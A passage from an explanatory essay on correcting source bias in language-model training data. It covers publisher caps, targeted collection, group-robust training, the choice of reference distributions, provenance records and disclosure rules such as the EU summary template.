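The cap discards the other 1,740 documents, which may contain facts that no other source reports. It can also penalise good sources in small languages. Limiting state media to 5% of the Māori pages in FineWeb2, for example, would discard more than a quarter of what public broadcasters supply. A cap on each website is also easy to evade. If S spread its documents evenly over ten sites, each would supply about 3% of the topic and the cap would remove nothing. A useful cap has to apply to owners and to groups of matching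 texts, because state-scripted articles often appear on sites other than the original ones.

**Targeted collection** fills gaps instead of discarding data. If the clinic recorded another 700 younger patients, it would have 600 older and 1,400 younger records, which match the district's proportions exactly and so need no weights. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that a collector who sets the selection probabilities also knows them exactly, so any remaining weights are exact. A few well-chosen samples can be enough, as in the simulated search by Zhang and colleagues.

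For text, the number of documents needed depends on how specifically the developer targets them. Bringing view A's share down to 52% would take about 38,000 balanced documents. Adding 1,800 documents that all take other views would bring it to 50%, but the developer would then be selecting by viewpoint and would have to justify the chosen balance. Some languages may not have enough unused text for either approach.

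**Robust training across groups** changes what the model optimises. Instead of the average error, it minimises the error of whichever group currently does worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average error in g).

With this method, a group's share of the data no longer determines its influence on the model. The developer needs to know each sample's group and usually accepts a somewhat higher average error. If the smallest group has only seven records, the model may memorise them. The method also can't repair biased selection within a group, such as a clinic that skips healthy older patients. And it gives whoever supplies the smallest group's data more influence over the model, which is how fairness constraints backfired in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.

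### Who decides the right mixture?

Correcting a biased source requires choosing a target distribution, so critics can reasonably object that a developer who "corrects" the web is imposing a view of what people ought to read. The objection is strongest for contested political topics, where there is no register or census on which to base the target.

Leaving the data uncorrected is also a choice. The mixture in a web crawl already reflects which publishers block crawlers, which filters the developer prefers and which governments flood the web with scripted news, and a developer who uses that mixture unchanged accepts those decisions. Uncorrected data is therefore not neutral, but this doesn't establish which correction is right.

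Some corrections require less judgement than others. A cap on how much text any one publisher can supply applies to all publishers, whatever they write, whereas weighting documents by viewpoint requires someone to classify the views and decide how common each should be. A cap can still have political effects, since one side may have a few large outlets and the other many small ones, but outsiders can check whether the developer applied it evenly.

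The developer can also publish the reference before training and report the bias under several. Suppose view A has 63% of the documents on topic T:

| Reference | View A in the reference | Bias of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All other sources in the crawl | 50% | +13 points |
| A survey of the public | 40% | +23 points |
| Publications by specialists | 70% | −7 points |

Here even the direction of the bias depends on the reference. If the bias were positive against all three references, the choice of reference would matter much less. The developer still has to train the final model on one mixture, but users can then see which mixture it was and disagree with it.

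### Provenance records and disclosure rules

All of these methods depend on knowing where each document came from. A useful provenance record would include the document's web address or supplier, its collection date, its owner, a fingerprint of its text for finding copies, and the number of times the model trained on it. Keeping these records costs little compared with training, but reconstructing them later may be impossible.

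Current disclosure rules require much less. The European Commission's template for public summaries requires developers to describe their main types of sources, give the amount of data in broad ranges and list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content. Developers don't have to report the share of data each domain supplied. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only a minimum for the amount of text, so a reader can't calculate any source's share from it.

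Even exact overall shares would hide a source like S, which is small overall but large on one topic. To reveal such a source, a summary would have to list the largest sources for each language and for a set of sensitive topics, with each source's share given at least as a band, such as 1% to 5% or 5% to 20%.

Developers have reasons to resist publishing a detailed breakdown of their sources. The mix is commercially valuable, and the breakdown would show an adversary which topics have so few documents that a small source could dominate them. Developers could reduce both risks by giving the full figures to an independent auditor, who would publish only ranges. The auditor would also need access to the data, because a list of domains doesn't show how much of one publisher's text has spread to other sites.
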